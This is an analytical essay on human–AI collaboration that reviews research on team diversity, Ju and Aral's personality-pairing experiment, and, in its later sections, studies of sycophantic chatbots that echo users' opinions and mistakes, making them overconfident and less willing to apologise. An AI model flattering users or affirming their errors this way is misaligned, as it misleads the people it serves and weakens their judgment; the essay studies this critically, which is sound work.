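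Differences can help a team by giving it more to draw on, such as facts, contacts and ways of approaching a problem. They can also make these resources harder to use, because people with different habits and vocabularies misunderstand each other more, may trust each other less, and sometimes split into factions. Differences in knowledge are the most likely to help more than they hurt, provided the knowledge is new to the other person. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* describes an MIT study in which an AI assistant didn't improve people's accuracy, and could reduce it, if they didn't realise it was telling them something they already knew.

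In 2024, Lukas Wallrich and colleagues published a meta-analysis of team diversity and performance that combined 2,638 effect sizes from 615 reports. It was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results. Teams did slightly better when their members differed more in demographic background, job-related traits such as training, or ways of thinking. But every average correlation was below .1, so each kind of difference accounted statistically for less than 1 percent of the variation in performance. The correlations were somewhat higher for complex and creative tasks.

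Wallrich and colleagues looked for circumstances in which diversity mattered a lot and found few, so the average near zero probably isn't the result of large gains and large losses canceling out.

### Carefulness and assertiveness

A team's average level of a personality trait is distinct from how much its members differ on that trait. Suzanne Bell's 2007 meta-analysis found that personality hardly mattered in laboratory teams. In workplaces, teams did better when they were more conscientious and more open on average, and when their least agreeable member was fairly agreeable, with correlations of roughly .25 to .4. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) cites Bell's meta-analysis as finding that differences in agreeableness within a team hurt its performance.

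Other meta-analyses found smaller effects. Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Not Birds of a Feather*. In 2006, Miranda Peeters and colleagues reported that team performance had a correlation of .24 with the team's average agreeableness and −.12 with the spread of agreeableness within the team. For conscientiousness, the correlations were .20 and −.24. A 2024 update by Han and colleagues, covering 45 studies and 3,331 teams, found no correlation larger than .10. The spread of most traits was largely unrelated to performance, but a mix of more and less open members helped with creative work.

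Mirroring would be bad for the founder, who is careless, even though the negative correlation for differences in conscientiousness seems to favor it. A careful assistant would raise the pair's average conscientiousness, while a careless one would only reduce the difference between them. A manager choosing a human team can get both benefits by picking only careful people, but an assistant's developer can't change the user.

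Similar partners do better on tasks where both must succeed, and different partners do better where one success is enough. For example, a project finishes on time only if everyone does their part, but one alert person can spot a missing cost. Suppose two partners succeed independently with probabilities *p* and *q*. The chance that both succeed is *pq*, and the chance that at least one does is *p* + *q* − *pq*. For a given total of *p* and *q*, making the two equal maximizes the first chance and minimizes the second.

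| Chance of success | Two partners at 60% | One at 90%, one at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | 84% | 93% |
| Both succeed | 36% | 27% |

Both pairs have the same average, but a developer has no reason to hold the average fixed. If the founder succeeds 30 percent of the time, raising the assistant's success rate from 30 to 90 percent raises the pair's from 51 to 93 percent on tasks where one success is enough, and from 9 to 27 percent on tasks where both are needed. Neither mirroring nor complementing the user is the right aim for a trait where more is better, so an assistant should be careful however careful its user is.

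Assertiveness may be different, because a team can have too much of it. In a 1999 study of 82 retail teams, George Neuman and colleagues found that teams did better when their members varied in extraversion, a trait that includes assertiveness, and when they were all fairly conscientious. The extraversion result fits the finding that people enjoyed working with their opposite in dominance. But neither Peeters nor Han found that a mix of extraverts and introverts generally improves performance.

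### A theorem about diverse problem-solvers

Some writers cite a mathematical result as proof that diversity beats ability. In 2004, the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about groups looking for the best of many possible solutions. Each solver starts from some solution and improves it until they get stuck, and then another takes over. Hong and Page made four main assumptions:

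- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- Every solver gets stuck somewhere short of the best solution.
- For every solution except the best, some type of solver can improve it.
- One type of solver is better on average than all the others.

Lu Hong and Scott Page proved that, with a large enough pool and a suitable group size, a group drawn at random does better than a group of the individually best solvers.

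For example, suppose the founder has four possible launch plans, worth 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. A strategist can turn the 40-point or 60-point plan into the 100-point one but can't improve the 80-point plan. An accountant can improve only the 80-point plan, turning it into the 100-point one. If each plan is equally likely as a starting point, the strategist reaches 95 points on average and the accountant 75. The ten best advisers in a large pool are therefore ten strategists, who all get stuck on the 80-point plan and still average 95 as a group. If the pool is half strategists and half accountants, ten advisers drawn at random will include both types 99.8 percent of the time, and a group with both types always reaches 100.

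Hong and Page also ran simulations in which the best solvers were not all identical. A group of ten randomly chosen solvers scored about 94.5 out of 100, and a group of the ten best scored about 92.6.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has almost no content. It assumes that the group of the best consists of copies of one solver, who gets stuck, while the random group contains every type of solver, one of whom can always make progress. Thompson also argued that the simulations showed a benefit of randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer countered in 2019 that diversity did explain the random groups' success. That same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that groups of the best solvers could beat random ones when the simulated problems were changed so that skill on one carried over to others.

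Thompson is right that the theorem can't show how often real groups meet its conditions. Its logic is still useful for thinking about assistants, because an assistant that copies its user's way of working is close to a second copy of the same solver and, as with averaging estimates, a second partner with the same errors adds nothing. But Hong and Page assumed that all solvers agree on which of two solutions is better, so a group always accepts an improvement. The founder, who values a plan without counting its costs, might reject an improvement. The theorem therefore covers what a team gains from its differences, but not the conflicts those differences can cause.

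### Ju and Aral's experiment

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, tested pairings of people and AI directly. In October 2024, they gave 1,258 Americans a ten-question Big Five survey, then had each spend 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report with a version of GPT-4o. Written instructions made the AI high or low on each of the five traits, independently and at random, giving 32 possible personalities. The two partners shared a screen. Every ten seconds the AI could send a message, edit the text, choose or generate an image, or wait, but only the human could submit an ad. Participants didn't learn whether their partner was a person or an AI until after the task.

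They produced 7,266 ads. Another 1,168 people each rated 40 ads from 1 to 7 on the text, the image and how likely they were to click. The overall score was the average of the three ratings.

Extraverted AI produced better text and conscientious AI produced worse text, whoever the partner was. However, when Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose a partner from six AI agents that differed only in their described personality, it chose the conscientious one in 69 percent of 150 trials, though it always chose the open one for creative ideas.

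Ju and Aral then looked at all 25 combinations of a human trait and an AI trait. Ten had a statistically significant effect on at least one of the three ratings.

| People high in | AI high in | Effect on the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Worse on all three ratings |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Worse text |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Lower likelihood of clicking |
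| Openness | Agreeableness | Worse text |
| Agreeableness | Extraversion | Worse text |
| Agreeableness | Openness | Worse images |
| Extraversion | Extraversion | Better text |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | Better text, images or both |
| Conscientiousness | Openness | Better text, images or both |
| Openness | Conscientiousness | Better text |

The top three rows show the largest effects on the overall score, at 0.39, 0.29 and 0.26 standard deviations. The largest is a little over half a point on the seven-point scale.

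These effects are differences between differences, so they are easy to misread. The next table gives invented scores that would produce a negative effect for extraverted people paired with conscientious AI.

| | AI low in conscientiousness | AI high in conscientiousness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 4.2 | 4.5 | +0.3 |
| Extraverts | 4.6 | 4.3 | −0.3 |

In this example, the pairing effect is −0.3 minus 0.3, or −0.6, but introverts with a careless AI produce the worst ads. So a negative pairing effect doesn't by itself establish the claim in Ju and Aral's abstract that extraverts paired with conscientious AI produced the lowest-quality ads.

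Participants barely noticed these differences. No pairing significantly affected their answers to a 35-question survey about teamwork, after correction for the number of tests. As in some human teams, people's ratings of the collaboration were a poor guide to the quality of the output.

### Mirroring, complementing or neither?

MIT Sloan's *What is personality pairing?* defines the term as giving AI agents traits that "complement human characteristics". But one of its two examples pairs conscientious AI with conscientious people, which is mirroring.

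Most of the 25 combinations test neither idea. An extravert's opposite is an introvert, not someone conscientious, and many extraverts are conscientious themselves. Only the five combinations that use the same trait for both partners compare mirroring with complementing. For these, the pairing effect equals

(high with high + low with low) − (high with low + low with high)

The effect is positive if matched partners do better and negative if opposites do. Of the five traits, extraversion and conscientiousness had positive effects on some ratings, and none had a significantly negative effect. This is modest support for mirroring, but it could be luck. If the four good results in the table had fallen at random among its ten rows, both same-trait rows would have been good about 13 percent of the time.

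The result for conscientiousness also counts against the idea that an assistant should make up for its user's weaknesses. A conscientious AI either helped careless people less than it helped careful ones or made their work worse. If we take this result at face value, the founder, who is both extraverted and careless, should avoid a conscientious assistant.

But that advice is about making attractive ads. The raters judged whether an ad was clear, appealing and worth clicking, and there was no hidden error for a careful partner to catch. The clearest effect of the instruction to be conscientious was longer opening messages, and an assistant that writes those could still leave the sums unchecked or forget the running costs.

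Extraverts paired with conscientious AI did worst on quality, but they may have produced more work. The MIT Sloan page reports from an earlier paper by Ju and Aral that conscientious AI made extraverts more productive. If these teams submitted more ads, they might have given each one less attention, and the $100 bonus on offer depended on both quantity and quality. Bloomberg Government's *AI Agents Make Humans More Productive, MIT Researchers Say* also described lower-quality work from this pairing in the earlier paper, but that isn't independent confirmation because both papers draw on the same experiment.

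Ju and Aral conclude that similarity and difference are "too coarse" to explain which pairings work, and that nobody could have fully predicted the good ones. Their data fit that conclusion better than they fit either mirroring or complementing. But the conclusion is less helpful to developers than it sounds, because a pattern that no principle explains may not carry over to another task.

### Did the AI fail to push back?

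Ju and Aral had a language model label the messages to find out what went wrong in the three worst pairings. In each of these pairings, the AI questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more than an AI with a low level of the same trait. Ju and Aral suggest these AIs were too compliant, which may have lowered the quality of the ads.

Such slight differences may be too small to be the main explanation, though that depends on how often the agents objected at all. If an AI objected once per session on average, a fall of a tenth would mean one fewer objection in every ten sessions. To produce the largest effect, a 0.57-point drop in the average score, each missing objection would have to lower its session's score by 5.7 points on a scale of only 1 to 7. If the agents objected ten times per session, the same fall would mean one fewer objection in every session, and the explanation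 would be much more plausible.

If conscientious AI pushes back less with everyone, that alone can't explain why extraverts did worse with it and conscientious people did better. Ju and Aral labelled messages to explain the three worst pairings, so their labels don't show that agents in the best pairings objected more. A preprint of the paper from earlier in 2026 even linked one successful pairing to more directive language between the partners. Directive language doesn't mean that either partner obeyed without question, but explanations of this kind are easy to find once the results are known.

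Perhaps the AI's personality affected the ads in ways the chat logs don't show. The agents could edit the text and choose images themselves, so an extraverted agent might have written livelier headlines. The size of this effect would depend on how much of the work the human left to the agent.

### How much weight the results can bear

The instructions changed the agents' behaviour only a little. Ju and Aral scored the AI's messages for signs of each trait, and the high and low versions differed by 0.12 to 0.17 of a standard deviation. Someone using these scores to guess which of two messages came from which version would be right about 54 percent of the time. The effects on the ads were more than twice as large as this change in the messages, which is odd unless the scores didn't measure whatever mattered.

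The article's main text also describes no adjustment for correlation among ratings of the same participant's ads. If all the raters finished, each participant's ads received about 37 ratings. Those ratings are not independent, because a person who writes one good ad will probably write another. When *n* ratings share a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if they were independent. With 37 ratings and a correlation of .05, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide. The article's findings, especially its smaller effects, therefore need confirmation.

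The field test was large, but it reveals less about pairing than it seems to. Ju and Aral ran 2,000 ads on the social network X, 1,152 of them from human–AI teams, and collected nearly 5 million views. Ads got 7.0 percent more clicks for each standard deviation increase in the rating of their text. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) also credits better text with lowering the cost per click, but Ju and Aral's paper associates that saving of about 30 cents with better images.

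If the 0.39 drop for the worst pairing were entirely in the text, it would be associated with about 2.7 percent fewer clicks. About 0.14 percent of views led to a click, or 1,400 per million views, so the drop would mean 38 fewer clicks per million. An advertiser with a large budget would care about this difference, but a small company might never notice it.

The preprint had a much more striking result, that ads made by neurotic people with neurotic AI had a click-through rate 55 percent higher than average. But 5 million views across 2,000 ads is only about 2,500 views and three to four clicks per ad, so a few ads that did well by chance can produce a large percentage difference. In the main text of the published article, Ju and Aral report no direct effect of pairing on clicks. Instead, they show that pairing affected the ratings and that ratings predicted clicks, a more cautious, indirect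 claim.

Every AI in this study had an assigned personality, and nobody received a partner chosen to suit them, so the experiment can't show that personalising an assistant works better than giving everyone the same good one. Since extraverted AI wrote better text on average, a developer might gain as much by making every assistant more extraverted.

The agents also ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was far less capable than the assistants of late 2026. Newer models may follow instructions about personality more closely, or produce good ads whatever their personality. Ju and Aral disclose that they have a financial interest, having co-founded Pairium, a company that sells AI personalisation. This doesn't make the results wrong, and they registered their plans in advance and published their data and code, but it is a good reason for other people to repeat the work.

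### What a replication would need

Other researchers should choose a few pairings in advance instead of searching through 25 again. The obvious choices are the three worst and the two successful same-trait pairings. The largest of many estimates tend to be too large, so the real effects are probably smaller than the published ones. If each person gets one score for all their ads and half the people are high on the trait, a study needs roughly 125/*d*² people to have an 80% chance of detecting a pairing effect of *d* standard deviations. That is about 820 people for an effect of 0.39 and almost 3,300 for an effect half that size.

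The AI's instructions would have to change its behaviour enough for people to notice, and a control group should work with an ordinary assistant. To test whether compliance explains the results, researchers could tell half of the conscientious agents to question weak ideas and half not to. If extraverts did badly with both kinds of agent, compliance would not be the cause.

Studies also need to cover tasks other than advertising. *Personality-Driven AI Agents* (Garg, M and DeLaPena, 2026) found no single best personality for an AI programming assistant. Conscientious agents earned the most consistent trust in programming, even though conscientiousness lowered the quality of text in the ads. A launch plan with a missing cost would test blind spots better, because researchers could check whether the final version includes that cost.

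The work should also last longer than 40 minutes. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a reanalysis suggesting that earlier assessments of such teams were too pessimistic. An extravert who finds a conscientious assistant tiresome in the first session may learn by the tenth which of its suggestions to use.

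## When agreement reinforces a user's mistake

A user who works with an assistant for months can learn which of its suggestions to trust, but only by finding out which ones were wrong. An assistant that agrees with the user's mistakes makes them harder to find. The user may even take the agreement as evidence that they are right and become more confident in the mistake.

### The feedback loop

Suppose the founder asks how to spend $150,000 advertising the transcription app. The assistant infers, from the request or from stored notes, that the founder wants to grow first and worry about profit later, and it writes a schedule for reaching 5,000 subscribers based on that view. The founder takes the schedule as a second opinion in favour of the plan and becomes more confident. Now assuming even more growth, the founder asks how many support staff the company will need at 20,000 subscribers. The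 company would lose $1 a month on each subscriber, or $20,000 a month before salaries, but an assistant that answers only the staffing question won't mention this loss.

People narrow their questions even without encouragement. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) give the example of someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful and searches for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The results then support the suspicion, and people don't realise that this is because of their own wording. According to Jain and colleagues, an early study of chatbots by Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) also found that people searched more selectively when they used language models for political explanations, which the study called a "generative echo chamber".

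### What agreement is worth

Suppose a user is 70 percent sure of each of 100 claims, and 70 of them are true. An independent adviser who is right 80 percent of the time will agree with 56 of the 70 true claims and 6 of the 30 false ones. Of the 62 claims the adviser agrees with, 56 are true, so agreement justifies raising the user's confidence to about 90 percent. The table compares this adviser with two others.

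| Adviser | True claims it agrees with | False claims it agrees with | Chance a claim is true if it agrees | Chance a claim is true if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 80% of the time | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 90% | 37% |
| Always agrees | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% | It never disagrees |
| Simply agrees half the time, otherwise answers like the independent adviser | 63 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 78% | 37% |

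Agreement from an adviser that always agrees should not change the user's confidence. Agreement from the half-flatterer justifies a small increase. Its disagreement is as strong evidence as the independent adviser's, because it disagrees only when it is answering honestly. It rejects 7 true claims and 12 false ones, the same proportion as the independent adviser, which rejects 14 and 24.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds. If an adviser simply agrees in a share *s* of cases and is otherwise right with probability *a*, its agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by

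(*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*))

and its disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/*a*. The second expression doesn't contain *s*, so flattery never weakens an objection. It only makes objections rarer. The half-flatterer lets 18 of the 30 false claims through, three times as many as the independent adviser.

A user who mistakes the adviser that always agrees for an independent one will go from 70 to 90 percent sure after hearing it agree. If they rephrase the question twice and count each new "yes" as fresh evidence, their confidence will rise to 97 and then 99 percent, though the chance that they are right is still 70 percent.

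They may also come to trust the adviser more. People who can't check an adviser's answers can reasonably use agreement as a rough guide, because a user who is usually right will agree more often with good advisers than with bad ones. On these 100 claims, an independent adviser who is right 60 percent of the time would agree with the user 54 times, one who is right 80 percent of the time 62 times, and one who is always right 70 times. Judged by agreement alone, an adviser that always agrees would seem better than one that is always right. If an assistant agrees with this user much more than 70 percent of the time, it must be copying the user's opinions or sharing the user's errors.

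### Examples chosen to fit

Even a user who reasons carefully can be misled if they are wrong about where the evidence comes from. Batista and Griffiths analyse an ideal reasoner who updates every belief as probability theory requires but assumes that a chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world. The chatbot actually chooses examples that fit the hypothesis the user has just stated.

Suppose 100 people are each 70 percent sure that small firms will pay for the founder's app. When the chatbot asks, 70 of them say that firms will pay and 30 say that they won't. It then tells each person a story, and 80 percent of the time the story supports that person's answer. So 62 people (56 of the 70 and 6 of the 30) hear an encouraging story and become 90 percent sure. The other 38 hear a discouraging one and drop to 37 percent. The average is still 70 percent, and it would be the same whether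 or not firms wanted the app, because the truth didn't affect which stories the chatbot told. If everyone keeps giving the same answer and hearing more stories, 70 people will end up nearly certain that firms will pay and 30 nearly certain that they won't. A fair sample of stories would have moved all 100 towards the right answer.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule, which was simply that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then received another sequence from OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

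| How the chatbot chose new sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the chatbot without special instructions did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm every guess. They rarely found the rule, yet they became slightly more confident. Most people who saw random sequences also failed, but they became less confident in their guess.

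Praise doesn't seem to be the cause. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking and chose sequences freely, and 11.8 percent found the rule, no worse than without the praise. The chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. The puzzle is also abstract and took about five minutes, so it is weak evidence about beliefs that people have held for years.

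### Recognising an echo is not enough

The obvious remedy is to tell people that an adviser's agreement isn't independent. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) describes an experiment that gave people roughly that information. Participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, saw estimates from three advisers, and could then revise their own. The on-screen explanations, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, said that the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100 on half the trials and were among the closest in the pool to the participant's own on the other half.

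Advice raised participants' confidence only when the researchers had selected it to agree with the participants. When given such advice, participants also bet on their final estimates more often, 58 percent of the time compared with 42 percent, although those estimates were less accurate.

The selected advisers agreed with one another as well as with the participant, so either kind of agreement could have raised confidence. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, separated the two by adding advisers who agreed with one another but not with the participant. Confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to the participant's first estimate. A single assistant that repeats the founder's opinion may therefore be as reassuring as several that do.

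People also pay too little attention to where a consensus comes from. In the four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion based on a single original source as in one based on several independent sources. If the founder checks the plan with a business partner who has asked the same assistant, the partner's opinion will add little evidence.

### What assistants do with knowledge of the user

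An assistant can only echo an opinion that it knows or can guess. To study how much this knowledge matters, Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for their usual questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from an online forum whose readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and a reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint at fault.

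| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a stored profile of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

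For three of the models, a short profile raised agreement far more than the conversations it summarised did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Not all of the increase is mirroring, since long conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, suggests that remembering a user doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

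Whether a model copied a student's political perspective depended more on what information it had about the student. Two of the models explained policies on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The student then rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views. The conversations made no difference overall, but when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred politics reasonably accurately for 45 percent of the students, and GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71 percent. Users can therefore get a more independent answer by not revealing their views, though this gets harder as assistants retain more about them.

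### Effects on people's judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report three experiments on quarrels, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being the person forum readers had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

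People whose chatbot sided with them rated themselves more in the right on a seven-point scale, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those whose chatbot had sided with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others. Yet people trusted the chatbot that sided with them 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. A developer that trains on users' ratings may therefore reward agreement, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

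The gap between the two groups combines the effects of endorsement and criticism, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read "neutral" replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one, in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot did not blame the other person more and were no less able to see that person's side. Much of the difference in the Cheng experiments may therefore come from criticism making people humbler. It is also unclear whether people in the real conflicts became surer of something false, because nobody knows who was right.

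Political opinions follow a similar pattern. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about four political topics, after recording their opinions and certainty (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot made opinions more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeing one had the opposite effect. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot were also more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased. But these chatbots were instructed to agree or disagree. Standard models had no effect on attitudes in the same study, according to Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

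Both sets of experiments suggest that the content of an assistant's replies does more harm than their tone. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts drove the change in opinions, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues found that whether a reply sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This is good news for developers who want to adapt an assistant's manner and keep its judgment independent, as long as training a model to be friendly doesn't also change its answers.

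### Advice that flatters and still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the feedback loop. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what to forecast for the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI before deciding, while others decided without one.

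The AI was clearly sycophantic, raising 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than people who had no chat, by 0.22 of a standard deviation, whereas entrenchment would have moved them further apart. On questions with correct answers, accuracy improved by 0.12 of a standard deviation. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent expected the AI to push people apart.

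People converged less after chatting with a more sycophantic version of the AI, but they didn't end up further apart than people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others.

The half-flatterer in the earlier example shows why discounting matters so much. Suppose a claim is true, and one group is 70 percent sure it's true while another is 70 percent sure it's false. Average belief in the claim is then 70 percent in the first group and 30 percent in the second, a gap of 40 points.

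| How the groups treat the half-flatterer's agreement | Average belief of those who leaned towards "true" | Average belief of those who leaned towards "false" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| They allow for the flattery | 74% | 39% | 35 points |
| They take it at face value | 85% | 31% | 54 points |

The same adviser moves people's views closer together if they discount its agreement and further apart if they don't. The calorie experiments suggest that people don't discount enough, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that they do. The results may differ because the calorie advisers gave only a number, while a chatbot also gives reasons, and even a flattering one sometimes mentions something the user had missed.

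The founder's case is less favourable than these experiments. Participants were seeing each problem for the first time, so their leanings were first impressions. The founder has left running costs out of three plans, and will benefit from the chat only if the assistant mentions those costs.

### What happens over weeks

Most of these experiments measured people's views straight after one conversation. Small effects could add up over months, or they could fade before the next conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives a rough idea of how fast they fade. In a preliminary test, a chatbot that presented social media favourably shifted people's attitudes by 0.168 of a standard deviation, and 0.101, or about 60 percent of the shift, remained three weeks later. If every conversation had the same effect and faded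 at the same rate, the total shift from one conversation every three weeks would level off at 0.168/(1 − 0.6), or 0.42 of a standard deviation. With one conversation a week, it would level off at about 1.1. The actual totals would probably be smaller, because people would already have heard the arguments in earlier conversations.

The main experiment found almost no cumulative effect. For eight weeks, a chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against participants' views on a universal basic income. Its covert arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 of a standard deviation, with no clear growth over time, while a single open conversation about the policy moved them by 0.36. However, 40 percent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy, and the group averaged only two or three such conversations per person. An assistant that echoes its user doesn't need to wait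 for an opening, because users bring up their own opinions. The result therefore shows that it is hard to slip an unwanted argument into everyday chats, but it is weak evidence about the effects of agreement.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of agreement itself in a three-week study of 1,364 people. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, many of them about questionable actions such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the agreeing chatbot did not become more certain of their views over the three weeks, and ended up no more certain than people with a neutral one. They were also no less humble about their knowledge and no more likely to rate themselves above average.

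This is the best evidence so far that the loop doesn't escalate for most people. But the researchers reset the chatbot's memory after every conversation, so it could not learn a user's views and repeat them in later conversations. Participants also chose from a list of topics each time, and may not have spent long on any one mistaken belief. Nobody has yet run the same test with an assistant that remembers its user over a months-long project.

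Averages can also hide rare cases of severe harm. Jain and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who became convinced during a 300-hour conversation that they had discovered a new mathematical formula. One case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but a study with 12 short sessions would not detect a problem that takes this long to develop.

### When mirroring does harm

Mirroring does the most harm when the assistant repeats a user's mistaken opinion, the user takes the agreement as independent support, and no outside check catches the mistake in time. If any of these conditions is missing, most of the danger is gone.

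An assistant that copies only the founder's short sentences lends no support to the plan. If the founder is right that small firms want the app, echoing that belief gives the founder undeserved confidence but doesn't lead to a worse decision. Copying opinions can be useful when the user knows the assistant is doing it. For example, the founder might ask for the strongest case for the plan before meeting investors, or for draft emails in the founder's own voice. Batista and Griffiths also point out that matching the user's expectations is often right in creative work, where the result is judged against the user's vision.

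How soon a user discovers a mistake depends heavily on the task. A programmer who is wrong about a line of code may find out within seconds, when the program fails, but the founder will find out only after spending the $150,000. Until then, another person is most likely to catch the mistake, and an agreeing assistant may make talking to someone else seem less necessary. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. Those who had the agreeing version felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and expected that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. In the three-week study, people with the agreeing chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one did, but found it slightly less satisfying (5.51 compared with 5.70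 on a seven-point scale). Similarly, the founder might still have dinner with an accountant friend every week but never bring up the plan.

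## When a different view corrects a mistake

Even if the plan came up at dinner, the accountant friend could save the founder's $150,000 only by being right about something the founder has wrong. The founder would also have to notice the objection and see that the friend's answer is better than the plan's. The same three conditions apply to an assistant that differs from its user. Most studies of advice look at only one of them, but simple arithmetic shows how they combine.

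### What a disagreement is worth

A user and an assistant might separately answer the same yes-or-no questions. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, and the pair gives the shared answer. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the user has to choose. Averaging two numerical estimates can cancel their errors even if nobody knows which is better, but a yes and a no can't be averaged.

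Let *B* be the share of questions that both get right, *D* the disagreement rate, and *q* the share of disagreements in which the user picks the right side. The pair is then right on

*B* + *qD*

Each partner's own accuracy is *B* plus the questions that only that partner gets right. Those extra questions, taken together, are all the disagreements, so the two accuracies add up to 2*B* + *D*, and their average is *B* + *D*/2. Putting this into the first expression gives

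joint accuracy = average accuracy + *D* × (*q* − ½)

The table applies the formula to 100 questions, of which the user gets 70 right and the assistant 75.

| Disagreements | Both right | Only the user right | Only the assistant right | Pair's score if *q* = 0.8 | Pair's score if *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 65 | 5 | 10 | 77 | 69.5 |
| 43 | 51 | 19 | 24 | 85.4 | 63.9 |

The assistant is equally accurate in both rows. With 43 disagreements, slightly more than the 40 that unrelated errors would produce, a user who chooses well gains more than 15 points over working alone. With 15 disagreements, a user who chooses equally well gains only 7 points. For a user who chooses badly, the assistant that disagrees more often does more harm.

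A user with a *q* of 0.3 does worse than one who ignores the assistant, who would always score 70. That score corresponds to a *q* of 0.33 in the top row and 0.44 in the bottom one. To score lower, a user must give way more readily when the assistant is wrong than when it is right. This can happen to someone who is most confident where they are mistaken. The founder might hold firm on costs, where the plan is wrong, and give in on whether small firms want the app, where the founder was right but hesitant.

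By the same formula, a user who can't tell good objections from bad ones gains nothing extra from an equally accurate assistant that differs more. Suppose the user switches to the assistant's answer in a share *a* of disagreements, whichever of them is right. In the top row, the user gains 10*a* right answers and loses 5*a*. In the bottom row, the user gains 24*a* and loses 19*a*. The net gain is 5*a* in both, so the pair scores between 70 and 75. A more accurate assistant would still help this user.

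### Do people pick the better answer?

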